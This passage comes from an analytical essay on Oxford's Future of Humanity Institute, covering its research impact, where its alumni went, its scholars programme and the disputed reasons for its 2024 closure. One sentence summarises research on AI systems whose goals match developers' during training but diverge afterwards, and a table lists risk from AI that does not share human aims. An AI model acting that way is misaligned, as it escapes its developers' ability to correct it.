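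Other teams published similar research. A team at Imperial College London published estimates for 11 European countries in *Nature* in June 2020, crediting lockdowns with most of the effect, and another group ranked measures across 79 territories that November. Brauner and colleagues mainly added a more convincing separation of the effects of targeted measures from those of a general lockdown than the Imperial team had managed. If their paper led even one government to avoid a few unnecessary weeks of stay-at-home orders, the benefit could easily exceed FHI's entire budget. But there is no public record of a government doing so, and the paper appeared in December 2020, after most of Europe had chosen its winter restrictions, although an earlier draft had been public since May.

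### *The Precipice* and the British government

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, just before Britain's first lockdown. It did for existential risk in general what *Superintelligence* had done for AI, and Ord put numbers on the dangers. These are his estimates of the chance that each will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Cause | Estimate |
|---|---|
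| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes, including others | 1 in 6 |

The estimate for natural causes has the firmest basis. Ord had worked on it at FHI with Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall, using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out the species each year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million (e^(−200,000/14,000)), so the true rate is almost certainly lower. This reasoning does not work for man-made dangers, because humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for only about 80 years and with advanced AI for far less. Ord's figures for those are personal judgements, which he says could easily be wrong by a factor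 of three. Critics reasonably complain that a table makes these guesses look as solid as the calculation about asteroids and volcanoes.

In September 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly. He used an image from *The Precipice*, comparing humanity to a sixteen-year-old, just old enough to get itself into serious trouble. This is probably the most famous official mention of any FHI research, but it is poor evidence that the book changed British policy. Johnson was asking other countries to do more about climate change before the Glasgow summit, which Britain had agreed to host before the book came out. He was also arguing for action on a danger that Ord considers a hundred times less likely than AI to end humanity's prospects.

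*Future Proof* dealt more with how government works. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the report in June 2021, and about half of its 11 authors had worked at FHI or GovAI. It recommended that the government appoint a chief risk officer and adopt the "three lines of defence" common in large companies, in which each department manages its own risks, a central office checks their work, and an independent body audits both. The Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned the report favourably in a speech.

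The government did part of this in December 2022, when it published a resilience framework, separated long-term planning from the handling of emergencies, and created the post of head of resilience. It did not create an independent chief risk officer. However, the government had promised a national resilience strategy in March 2021, three months before *Future Proof* appeared. A House of Lords committee also recommended a chief risk officer in December 2021, after taking evidence from many people, and COVID-19 had made the weakness of British planning obvious. *Future Proof* may have influenced the details, but ministers already intended to act.

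In *The Precipice*, Ord also recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus by post. Biosecurity specialists had proposed this long before him. The largest suppliers had been screening orders under their own agreement since 2009, and the American government published guidance in 2010. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024.

At the UN, Ord contributed to the 2020 *Human Development Report* and advised the Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations. In 2024 the member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which is not legally binding. Other influences on it included a 2015 Welsh law on the well-being of future generations and years of similar demands from climate campaigners. Ord's advice probably helped to place extinction alongside these more familiar concerns, which is a smaller achievement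 than causing the declaration.

### Work done for other funders

Some of FHI's research, such as the Amlin project on shared catastrophe models, had little to do with what its later donors wanted. If a popular model underestimates a risk, every insurer that uses it will charge too little and hold too little money, and they may all fail together. FHI's researchers studied how shared models create these hidden links between insurers, how people look for errors mainly when they dislike a result, and how the industry could use a wider variety of models.

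The Amlin project was close to FHI's main interests because it applied an earlier concern about faulty models to an industry that depends on them. In 2010 Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg had published a paper on calculations that give a disaster a tiny probability, such as the safety case for a particle accelerator. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but one such calculation in 10,000 contains a serious mistake, and the risk when there is a mistake is one in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure.

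The project also produced a white paper, and another Oxford institute later took over the research. Sandberg does not say whether insurers adopted the project's scoring system. If they did, insurers and their customers would benefit most, and they could have paid for such research themselves, as Amlin did.

Frey and Osborne's study came from the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which began in 2011. They asked machine learning researchers to judge whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations, and used the answers to train a program that estimated the risk of automation for 702. They concluded in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what would be technically possible, not what employers would do, but many journalists took the figure as a forecast that half of all jobs would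 disappear. American employment grew over the following ten years.

The more serious criticism is that their method overlooked differences between jobs with the same title, many of which include tasks that are hard to automate. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at what individual workers did and put the American figure at 9%. The original study still gave governments a reason to think about automation early, although economists such as Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee had already raised the subject. Its startling and widely misunderstood estimate may have confused the debate as much as it helped.

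Whether the Amlin research and Frey and Osborne's 47% study count as return depends on what the funder wanted. Amlin got the research it paid for. The Martin School wanted research on the effects of future technology, and the 47% study was one of the most visible results of its funding. A donor who cares only about existential risk can exclude both, as long as they also subtract the study's share of the Martin School's £1.2 million technology grant from C.

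Amlin's funding may also have supported existential risk research indirectly. Sandberg admits that during the early European project on human enhancement, FHI produced the results the funder required while protecting time for the questions its researchers cared about. If FHI did the same with Amlin's £0.9 million, and a third of the time it paid for went to existential risk, donors interested in that subject received about £0.3 million of work free. If instead the insurance project took up time that other donors were paying for, those donors were subsidising Amlin. FHI's published records do not show how its researchers divided their hours.

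## Where staff and scholars went, and what surveys say drew people in

Many of the people FHI's funders supported now hold senior posts elsewhere. Ough writes that the institute "produced a generation of researchers and leaders" for AI companies, think tanks and governments. "Produced" may be too strong, because an institute that hires exceptional people will have exceptional alumni even if it teaches them nothing. To judge what the funding achieved, a donor needs some idea of what these people would have done without FHI.

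### Seventeen careers

The table lists people who worked at FHI first, then those with a looser connection. Some FHI dates are approximate. The later posts date from between 2024 and early 2026, and some people may have moved since.

| Person | Connection with FHI | Later career |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Researcher until 2024 | AI governance at the Oxford Martin School |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Administrator, early 2010s | Runs a research programme on AI at Cambridge |
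| Nick Beckstead | Researcher until 2014 | Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund, then the Secure AI Project |
| Katja Grace | Researcher, mid-2010s | Leads AI Impacts |
| Owain Evans | Researcher from the mid-2010s | Leads Truthful AI, a research group in California |
| Jan Leike | Researcher for some months in 2016 | DeepMind, OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | Researcher until 2018 | OpenAI, then an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies |
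| Andrew Snyder-Beattie | Research director until 2019 | Leads biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy |
| Allan Dafoe | Head of AI governance, 2017–21 | Google DeepMind |
| Ben Garfinkel | Researcher, 2017–21 | Director of GovAI |
| Jade Leung | Researcher from 2017 | OpenAI, then Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Jan Kulveit | Researcher, 2018–23 | Leads an AI research group at Charles University in Prague |
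| Robert Long | Led work on digital minds, early 2020s | Leads Eleos AI, which studies AI welfare |
| Cassidy Nelson | Research scholar from 2018, then biosecurity staff | Biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Lewis Hammond | Doctoral affiliate from 2019 | Cooperative AI Foundation |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Intern | OpenAI, then his own investment fund |
| Jason Matheny | Research associate, 2000s | American government, then president of the RAND Corporation |

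The table lists these people because they are well known, so it cannot show how many of FHI's other staff left the field or had unremarkable careers.

FHI can claim little credit for the careers of some of the most famous people associated with it. Sandberg mentions that Aschenbrenner was an intern when he and Philip Trammell modelled how economic growth affects existential risk. He became famous in 2024 for essays arguing that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and an internship several years earlier can explain little of that fame. Sandberg also calls Matheny an FHI alumnus, and notes that he began the forecasting tournaments that led to "superforecasting", the study of people who are unusually good at predicting events. But he began them at an American intelligence research agency, which probably contributed much more to his later career than FHI did.

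Leike's time at FHI was also short. He had just finished a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, so he already had the expertise that made him valuable. He worked on learning from human feedback at DeepMind and OpenAI, which deserve more credit for that research than FHI does.

### Why most contracts ended

FHI expected most of its recruits to leave. Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss people, according to Sandberg, so the institute hired people on two- or three-year contracts and, he estimates, offered "maybe about 30%" of them an extension. This policy let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates. Sandberg thinks it also favoured people who loved the work over those who mainly wanted a career.

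The other 70% in his estimate did not necessarily fail, since some had posts tied to a particular project and others probably found a better job before their contract ended. People who left also took FHI's ideas to other organisations. But the policy only worked if the institute could keep recruiting. If 40 people all reached the end of their contracts and FHI kept 30% of them, it would have 12 staff left, so a hiring freeze could shrink it quickly even if nobody resigned.

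Oxford's rules also limited whom FHI could take a chance on. Sandberg complains that the university made it impossible to hire people without a conventional academic background, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university, and says that in practice this prevented FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups. These requirements also weaken FHI's claim to have made its researchers' careers, since anyone who met them already had good prospects.

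### The scholars and doctoral students

FHI opened the Research Scholars Programme in 2018 to find and train a different kind of researcher, because many applicants for its ordinary posts had seemed too attached to narrow topics. Times Higher Education's *Oxford career oasis gives scholars time to escape tunnel vision* describes the programme as giving early-career researchers two years to think about macrostrategy.

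Scholars received a salary and chose most of their own work. They could take on six-week projects with a supervisor, and each had an adviser who met them every fortnight. In their second year, they were meant to spend three to six months on one project. The work did not have to be academic, and according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme*, scholars also wrote software, ran summer schools, and advised the Czech and British governments on COVID-19 and the Mexican government on AI.

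The Future of Humanity Institute first advertised about six places on its Research Scholars Programme, but it took nine of roughly 150 applicants in 2018 and ten of roughly 250 in the next round. It planned to take eight in the third. A shorter summer fellowship took 27 of about 300. These figures come from one of the organisers, in the comments on *What FHI’s Research Scholars Programme is like*, and count the people who started, so slightly more received offers. The freeze seems to have prevented a fourth round of the scholars programme. If the third was as large as planned, the programme had about 27 scholars in total.

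The scholars were not especially well paid. The job description for the institute's Senior Research Scholar post lists a salary of £32,236 to £36,609. If the £1.3 million that Open Philanthropy gave in May 2020 paid for eight scholars, each cost about £160,000 over two years, more than twice their salary for that period. The rest would have gone on expenses such as pensions, travel, programme staff and university overheads.

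Applicants had to list questions that interested them and projects that might be valuable, then explain their biggest doubts about two of their own ideas. Those who passed did a trial task, and the best had an interview. FHI did not require a first-class degree or much research experience. An organiser recalled that just under half of the successful applicants had been strangers to everyone on the selection committee. About half of the rest had spoken to that organiser once, and usually to nobody else on the committee. The programme therefore reached some people outside FHI's circle.

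Ten scholars left the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020. Its *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of the eight who were willing to make them public.

| Next step | Scholars |
|---|---|
| A post at FHI | Cassidy Nelson, Max Daniel, Chris van Merwijk |
| A research post elsewhere | Carina Prunkl, Ashwin Acharya |
| A new research organisation | Ozzie Gooen |
| A doctorate at Oxford | Ondrej Bajgar |
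| A master's degree | Xavier Tierney |

The programme was clearly useful to FHI as a source of staff, since three of the eight scholars stayed there. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Gooen $200,000 for his new institute, so at least one outside funder thought well of a scholar's plans. But these were early outcomes, and FHI does not seem to have followed up on these scholars or published a similar list for later ones.

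The best-known research by a scholar may be *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which van Merwijk wrote with four co-authors. The paper explains how training could produce an AI system whose own goal happens to match the developers' goal during training but leads to different behaviour afterwards. AI alignment researchers still use its vocabulary. The lead author, Evan Hubinger, was not at FHI, so the programme deserves only part of the credit.

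The scholars also included Carla Zoe Cremer, who later co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, the critique of the field's "techno-utopian" outlook. While a scholar, she and Jess Whittlestone wrote a prize-winning paper on how to recognise early signs of important progress in AI. A field that depends so heavily on judgement benefits from good critics, though some donors would not have wanted to fund one.

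FHI also began funding doctoral students in 2018, from subjects including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. The scholarships were for students at Oxford whose work already suited FHI, so they probably changed fewer people's direction than the scholars' programme did. FHI also had doctoral affiliates with outside funding. For example, a British research council and DeepMind paid for Bajgar's degree. There seems to be no public record of how many students FHI funded or what became of them.

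### Selection or training

Alumni's careers can be a misleading guide to how much a programme helped them. Suppose 150 people apply for nine places, and the nine chosen would each have a 50% chance of an important career even without the programme, compared with 10% for each of the other applicants. Suppose also that two years at FHI raise the scholars' chance from 50% to 60%.

On average, 5.4 of the nine scholars will then have important careers, but the programme will have caused only 0.9 of those careers. Comparing the scholars with the rejected applicants would suggest that the programme raised their chances by 50 percentage points, when it actually raised them by ten.

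FHI's recruits often had good prospects before they arrived. In Sandberg's history, Bostrom recalls that Carrick Flynn came with a Yale law degree and volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks. With that degree and commitment, Flynn would probably have found useful work without FHI.

A better comparison would be with applicants who reached the interview and narrowly missed a place. FHI must once have known who they were, but nobody seems to have published such a study. It might not have been conclusive, because with 19 scholars and 19 near misses, chance alone would often produce a difference of 15 percentage points, and the study could easily miss a real effect of ten. The few people who turned down offers are another possible comparison group. The selectors rated them as highly as the scholars, but they may have declined because they had something better to do.

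There is no comparison group, so the scholars' own accounts are some of the best evidence available. In 2020, about 11 of the 19 scholars answered questions for *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*. One said that joining was the best career decision they could have made at the time and that the programme had helped them become established in a new field. Another thought it had done much more for their personal growth and "soft skills" than for their career or their effect on the world.

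Several scholars struggled with the freedom. One had enjoyed self-directed work in mathematics, where it is possible to tell whether a proof is valid, but at FHI constantly had to choose between methods from any discipline without knowing whether the work was going well. Another gave fewer talks and attended fewer conferences than in a previous two-year job. The organiser who collected the answers published them to inform possible applicants, and warned that the answers were probably not representative. The complaints make the praise more believable, but the scholars answered while still in the programme or just after leaving it.

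The timing of a career change can also help suggest whether FHI influenced it. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a good example, because he trained in genomics before becoming FHI's administrator and has worked on existential risk ever since. Nelson went from scholar to joint head of FHI's biotechnology team within two years, then moved into policy on the same subject. Without FHI, both might have had successful careers in other fields.

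Ord's case is less clear. His early work on effective altruism was about global poverty, including a paper on how a poor choice of health programme could lose 99% of the possible benefit. He turned to existential risk while at FHI and published *The Precipice* in 2020. But many effective altruists who never worked at FHI made the same change in those years. FHI may have influenced them too, in which case its effect was larger than a study of its staff would show.

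Dafoe and Brundage were already interested in AI when they arrived, though FHI may have given them better colleagues and a few more years on the subject than they would otherwise have had.

### What people remember as important

Surveys can help show whether FHI also influenced people it never employed. Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people between September and November 2020, most of whom worked on improving the long-term future or were interested in doing so. It mainly invited people whom its staff or advisers knew and expected to do an unusual amount of good. The questionnaire took most respondents about three hours.

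Respondents first listed what had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, and picked the four most important things. They later rated 34 organisations, bodies of writing and discussion groups. Open Philanthropy gave one point for slight help, three for help and ten for a lot of help, and subtracted the same amounts for hindrance. It also produced a weighted version of each result, giving more weight to people whose careers it thought were more valuable.

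FHI and Bostrom's works did well on several of these measures. So did the careers service 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. Open Philanthropy treated Bostrom's works, including papers he wrote before FHI existed, as a single item, so this ranking cannot show how much of their influence came from *Superintelligence*.

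Fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named FHI among their four most important influences, but this was enough for fifth place among the organisations, authors and other influences that Open Philanthropy counted separately. Those mentions made up less than 2% of the 867 answers to that question, but respondents could list anything, including things no grant could provide, such as their mothers or a generous temperament. On the points measure, no influence received more than 10% of the total.

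Open Philanthropy had expected that a few organisations might have had over 100 times as much effect as the rest, but the highest scorers received about 40 times as many points as the lowest. This is some evidence that no single institute or book accounted for most of the influence that drew respondents into the field.

The exact rankings are questionable. After seeing the list of 34 organisations, works and groups, about a fifth of a sample of 50 respondents changed their minds about which had mattered most. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, suspected that people sometimes answered whether they liked an organisation instead of whether it had helped them. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of their field, could see their names. FHI's leaders were among those who advised Open Philanthropy on the survey's design, although this does not mean that they influenced the results.

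Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* attributes part of Oxford's popularity for graduate study among respondents to FHI and the Global Priorities Institute. Some respondents also had a connection with FHI. OpenAI scored much better in the weighted results because its own employees rated it highly and Open Philanthropy gave their careers a high weight. FHI's staff and students may have raised FHI's score in a similar way.

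The survey mostly captured influences from 2015 to 2018, a favourable period for FHI soon after *Superintelligence* came out. It could not capture many people whom FHI or the wider movement had put off, because they would not have received an invitation. Open Philanthropy asked whether something else would have had the same effect, but did not use the answers in its rankings. The rankings are therefore closer to measuring V₁ than the difference between V₁ and V₀.

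But a survey like this can miss indirect influence. A few respondents mentioned *Wait But Why*, a popular blog whose 2015 articles on superintelligence drew heavily on Bostrom's book. Someone who came into the field through those articles might not have thought to credit FHI.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a broader survey from the same year, found different influences. The most common positive ones were personal contact with other effective altruists, 80,000 Hours, the charity evaluator GiveWell and local groups. It had about ten times as many respondents, many of whom cared more about global poverty than about extinction. FHI seems to have mattered mainly to a small group of people with unusual interests, which is what its founder intended. Neither survey can show what has drawn people in since ChatGPT made AI risk a subject of daily news.

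### Careers at AI companies and funders

At least five people in the table have worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. FHI did good by preparing some of them if people who worry about safety make these companies more careful, but it did harm if the companies mainly use such people to build more powerful systems and reassure the public.

Leike's career illustrates both possibilities. He led OpenAI's alignment research until May 2024, when he resigned and publicly complained that safety had taken second place to new products. An outsider could not have made that criticism with the same authority. He then joined Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI to build the most capable models.

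The careers of people who went to funders are also hard to value. Snyder-Beattie joined Open Philanthropy, where he directs a large part of the world's private spending on biosecurity. Open Philanthropy would have hired someone else and given the money away anyway, so FHI can take credit only for the difference between his choices and that person's, and only to the extent that FHI improved his judgement or helped him get the job.

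Beckstead, a former FHI researcher, was working for Open Philanthropy, the institute's main funder, when it made its first large grants to FHI. His presence gave Open Philanthropy first-hand knowledge of FHI but made its good opinion of the institute less independent. He later ran the Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. He and his colleagues resigned when the business collapsed in November 2022, and some grantees never received the money they had been promised.

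## Why Oxford closed the institute, according to those involved

Almost everything the public knows about the closure comes from people who worked at FHI. The Faculty of Philosophy has not published its reasons, and its chair declined to comment to Ough. Oxford wrote in a statement that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided, after doing so, to close the institute. With little else to go on, Cherwell, a student newspaper, and The Oxford Times both repeated FHI's complaint about "administrative headwinds" in the faculty and quoted Sandberg on the institute's "gradual suffocation".

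This evidence is one-sided, though some of FHI's former staff blame the faculty for nearly everything and others think Bostrom caused much of the trouble himself. Their admissions deserve more weight than their accusations, because they saw how FHI behaved but can only guess the faculty's motives.

### From the freeze to the closure

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | FHI wins the largest donation in the faculty's history, and the faculty gets a new chair |
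| 2020 | The faculty freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising |
| August 2021 | Owen Cotton-Barratt resigns and criticises Bostrom's management in a letter |
| Early 2022 | The faculty reviews FHI |
| November 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses |
| January 2023 | Bostrom publishes a racist email he wrote in 1996, with an apology, and Oxford suspends him |
| August 2023 | Oxford finds in Bostrom's favour, and he returns to work |
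| Late 2023 | The faculty announces that it will not renew the remaining contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | Oxford closes FHI |

Accounts differ on when the freeze began. Sandberg gives 2020 and Ough late 2020, while former staff have also mentioned early and late 2021. These dates may refer to different moments. One researcher received an offer in late 2020 and started work in October 2021, so new people were still arriving long after FHI had lost the right to recruit. The Research Scholars Programme tried to recruit in January 2021 but could not.

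Former staff describe a hiring freeze that applied only to FHI and continued after other parts of the faculty were hiring again. This is easily confused with the restrictions on recruitment that Oxford introduced across the university when the pandemic began, which would not be a sign of hostility to FHI.

Sandberg blames the faculty for the hiring freeze, while Ough writes that the university imposed it. Both may be right in a sense, since the faculty ran FHI's affairs but the university was the legal employer. A donor who wanted the freeze lifted would have needed to know which of them could lift it.

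Little is public about the 2022 review. A researcher who worked at FHI at the time never heard its outcome. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator, has said he was still working with Oxford that year to find a solution, so the faculty had probably not yet decided to close the institute.

Sandberg dates the decision on staff contracts to late 2023, but Lewis Hammond, a doctoral affiliate, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to collect his computer. Hammond said he was not even surprised to hear it that way. The decision may not have covered him, or nobody may have told him about it. Ough dates the collapse of FTX to October 2022, a month too early.

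### The case against the faculty

Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the faculty's restrictions were meant to throttle FHI. Bostrom described a clash of cultures in which the faculty thought of hiring as finding somebody to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them 40 years later, while FHI wanted to hire quickly as its questions changed. Sandberg adds that it was almost impossible to arrange a senior post for anyone from outside philosophy. This was a serious obstacle because FHI's main subjects included AI and biosecurity.

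The best-known piece of evidence is a joke by an FHI administrator, who invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. At five minutes each, 308 emails take about 26 hours, or three and a half working days. The salary cost is modest, but the delay could be harmful if someone was waiting for the money, and FHI had many grants.

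The number of emails does not show who caused them. Some may have been sent to chase a slow official, and others to supply forms that FHI should have filled in earlier. The administrator who sent them has insisted that the number is no exaggeration and blames Oxford for killing FHI. But even an accurate count is evidence of inefficiency rather than a wish to harm the institute, because Oxford is slow with everybody.

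The university also found a grant for wider COVID-19 forecasts too difficult to accept. Paying outside software engineers from a charitable grant raises questions about contracts, tax and ownership of the code, so a cautious university might have hesitated whoever was asking. Failing to accept the grant was still a serious failure, because a forecast that arrives three months late is useless in a pandemic.

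Bostrom once saw some advantage in Oxford's slowness. In a 2018 poem, which Sandberg reprints, he wrote that the university's "magisterial inefficiency" leaves hiding places where fragile weeds can bloom. For most of its life, FHI had been small enough to go largely unnoticed. By 2018 it was about to become larger than the faculty that housed it, with far more non-philosophers than philosophers, and the faculty could no longer ignore it.

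The dates give some support to the view that the faculty's attitude changed. FHI had been doing unconventional research in the same faculty since 2005, and several members of staff told Ough that relations worsened after the new chair arrived in 2018. However, FHI was also growing quickly at that point, and a new chair who inherited a large institute with a record of breaking small rules might have tightened control without disliking its research.

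Oxford told Bostrom that it did not have the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. This is plausible, since a philosophy faculty mostly employs people to teach philosophy and has few administrators. But FHI had more money than it could spend and would surely have paid for more of them. If the faculty's only problem was a shortage of staff, it is hard to see why the two sides could not find a solution in three years. Either the faculty did not want FHI to grow, or the two sides no longer trusted each other enough to agree on one.

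### The case against FHI's management

The faculty also found FHI hard to deal with. Ough gives examples of what annoyed it: staff used Gmail instead of the university's email, travelled without risk assessments, and forgot to cancel a SIM card bought for a visitor, so the faculty kept paying the bill. Each lapse is trivial, but an employer legally responsible for 40 people may still worry that there are others.

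Ó hÉigeartaigh, who arrived in 2011, has written that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He recalls that people at FHI regarded the faculty's head of administration at the time as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the administrator once a month to go through what FHI wanted to do. Nearly all of it turned out to be possible, though sometimes FHI had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell somebody in advance. The administrator was soon working overtime to help FHI meet its deadlines, and one Easter Monday he helped sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

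This is the best evidence that the conflict was avoidable, at least in 2011, but it is one man's memory of his own success. He accepts that by the end both sides may have been too angry for a monthly meeting to help, and he left about five years before the freeze. He also thinks Oxford behaved very badly at times, although not much worse than he would expect of such an old and enormous institution.

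Cotton-Barratt worked at FHI in its later years. In the resignation letter he showed to Ough, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who did not put enough effort into communicating with his staff. He thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed the institute. A former researcher has said the letter also blamed this bad relationship for FHI's inability to hire or raise funds.

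Cotton-Barratt sent the letter to FHI's staff and some of its allies, and it eventually reached the faculty, though not through him. Bostrom thinks it was well meant but set FHI back about a year in its dealings with the university. He may be right, since the faculty was already worried about FHI's management and could now read that a senior colleague agreed. But the letter cannot have caused the freeze, which had begun several months earlier.

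Sandberg's history has a section on FHI's failures that supports much of this criticism. He writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics, made serious missteps when communicating with other parts of Oxford, and did not replace its informal structure gracefully as it grew. These admissions are hard to dismiss because Sandberg worked at FHI for 18 years and his history otherwise blames the faculty.

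The long hours FHI's administrators worked fit both explanations equally well. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts, sometimes worked 22 hours a day. When she left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. Bostrom presents such effort as proof of how good his people were and how much the university demanded of them. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks FHI should have stopped praising people for working absurd hours and fixed the problem that made those hours necessary.

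Some former colleagues reasonably defend Bostrom by arguing that universities constantly press unusual researchers to become more normal, and that a director who always gave way would have ended up with an ordinary philosophy department. On this view, the stubbornness that annoyed the faculty also kept FHI's research original. If so, donors could not have had original work such as *Superintelligence* without the stubbornness that contributed to the institute's early closure.

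Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that Bostrom's stubbornness protected FHI's independence, but points out that most of the quarrels had nothing to do with ideas. Completing a risk assessment, for example, doesn't stop anyone from thinking freely about human extinction. FHI could have given way on the paperwork and saved its goodwill for the few disputes that affected its research. This seems right, although it asks a lot of Bostrom, who as director could have spotted which rules mattered but wanted to sit undisturbed in his office. Singh told Ough that she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years.

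### The email, effective altruism and FTX

In 1996, when he was 23, Bostrom joined a discussion on a transhumanist email list about offensive styles of writing. He wrote, in cruder words, that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that he did not dislike Black people, and used a racial slur to illustrate how he expected others to interpret his statement. By his own account, he apologised within 24 hours.

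Émile Torres found the email more than 26 years later. Bostrom heard that it was about to become public and published it himself with a new apology, which Sandberg posted on Twitter on 9 January 2023. Bostrom called the email disgusting and repudiated it completely. But he also wrote that he lacked the expertise to say whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, and many readers thought he should have rejected the idea outright. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and a biosecurity researcher resigned over Bostrom's attitude.

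Oxford publicly condemned the views in the email, suspended Bostrom and began an investigation with the faculty. In August 2023 a representative of the university told him they did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom later asked whether the email had anything to do with the closure, and says the university told him it had not. According to Ough, Oxford has not contradicted this.

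The university's denial is not conclusive, because Oxford had cleared Bostrom in August and could hardly have announced a few months later that it was closing his institute over the same email. But the dates partly support the denial. The freeze had begun more than two years before the email became public, and most of the staff had left by then. The email therefore cannot explain why FHI was in trouble, though it could explain why the institute did not recover.

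The suspension may have done more damage than the email. Oxford forbade Bostrom to contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. When his staff asked the university about their future, it refused to discuss this with them because that was the director's job. For about seven months, nobody could negotiate for FHI while the short contracts of its remaining staff were running out.

FHI's association with effective altruism had become awkward too. In 2021 it moved to Trajan House, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar organisations. In the summer of 2022 people from the building, including some FHI staff, were travelling back and forth to the Bahamas, where Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give away a fortune. By the end of the year his exchange, FTX, had collapsed, and the fraud behind it had embarrassed those he had supported. A former employee of the Centre for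 Effective Altruism told Ough that Oxford seemed to have a "weird beef" with the movement, apparently because of personal grudges.

There is no direct evidence that FTX influenced the decision, though a university might understandably have wanted to keep its distance afterwards. Oxford continued to employ people with similar interests, including Toby Ord, who helped to found effective altruism and moved to the Oxford Martin School. In its statement on the closure, Oxford said that FHI had made an important contribution to an emerging field, and that it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work.

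### The other institute in Trajan House

Comparing FHI with the Global Priorities Institute comes closest to testing these explanations. Both belonged to the same faculty, had offices in the same building, shared some funders and had close ties to effective altruism, but the Global Priorities Institute could recruit when FHI could not.

| | FHI | Global Priorities Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 2005 | 2018 |
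| Hiring after 2020 | Only by special permission | Continued |
| Typical work | Books, reports, policy advice, papers in many fields | Papers in philosophy, economics and psychology |
| Closed | April 2024 | July 2025 |

The comparison with the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) counts against the idea that the faculty objected to FHI's subjects. GPI's *History of GPI* lists papers on human extinction, AI takeover, digital minds and how to design an AI that will let people switch it off, all of which FHI had studied. FHI's links to effective altruism are also a weak explanation for its closure, because GPI survived for more than two and a half years after FTX collapsed.

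The two institutes differed in how they worked. Researchers at the Global Priorities Institute published in journals that philosophers and economists respect, such as *Noûs*, *Ethics* and the *American Economic Review*. The institute held 20 academic workshops, named its annual lectures after Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson, and trained young economists who went on to places such as Stanford and MIT. Any faculty would recognise these as achievements. FHI often published its best ideas in technical reports or popular books rather than in academic journals.

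Critics of FHI's management can point out that its neighbour coped with the same bureaucracy. Critics of the faculty can reply that it rewarded the neighbour for behaving like a normal department and punished FHI for not doing so, which is what Bostrom meant by the "pressure to conform" that Cherwell quotes.

The comparison with the Global Priorities Institute is also less fair than it looks, because that institute was new, whereas FHI at its peak had about 40 staff and 15 years of accumulated grievances. When FHI was as young, in 2012, it was hiring people and getting on tolerably well with the faculty's administrators. Perhaps the Global Priorities Institute would have had the same problems if it had grown as large. One observer claimed that it avoided the faculty by hiring through an outside foundation. A former FHI researcher disputed this, believing that most or all of the institute's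 staff were university employees. If the claim is even partly true, the comparison is weaker evidence of the faculty's willingness to hire.

The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years, and has given no reason in its own history. Hilary Greaves, its founding director, had stepped down some years before. Her successor, the economist Eva Vivalt, wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to do the job, so the institute may have needed another director before long. It may also have run short of money or lost the faculty's support.

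Why the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed matters for judging FHI. GPI published in the right journals and followed the rules, so if the faculty withdrew its support anyway, behaving better might have kept FHI open for only another year or so. If GPI closed because its money or its director's leave ran out, its closure is not evidence about the faculty. In either case, FHI lasted almost three times as long as GPI, which is relevant to any claim that FHI should have followed GPI's model.

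### Plans to save FHI

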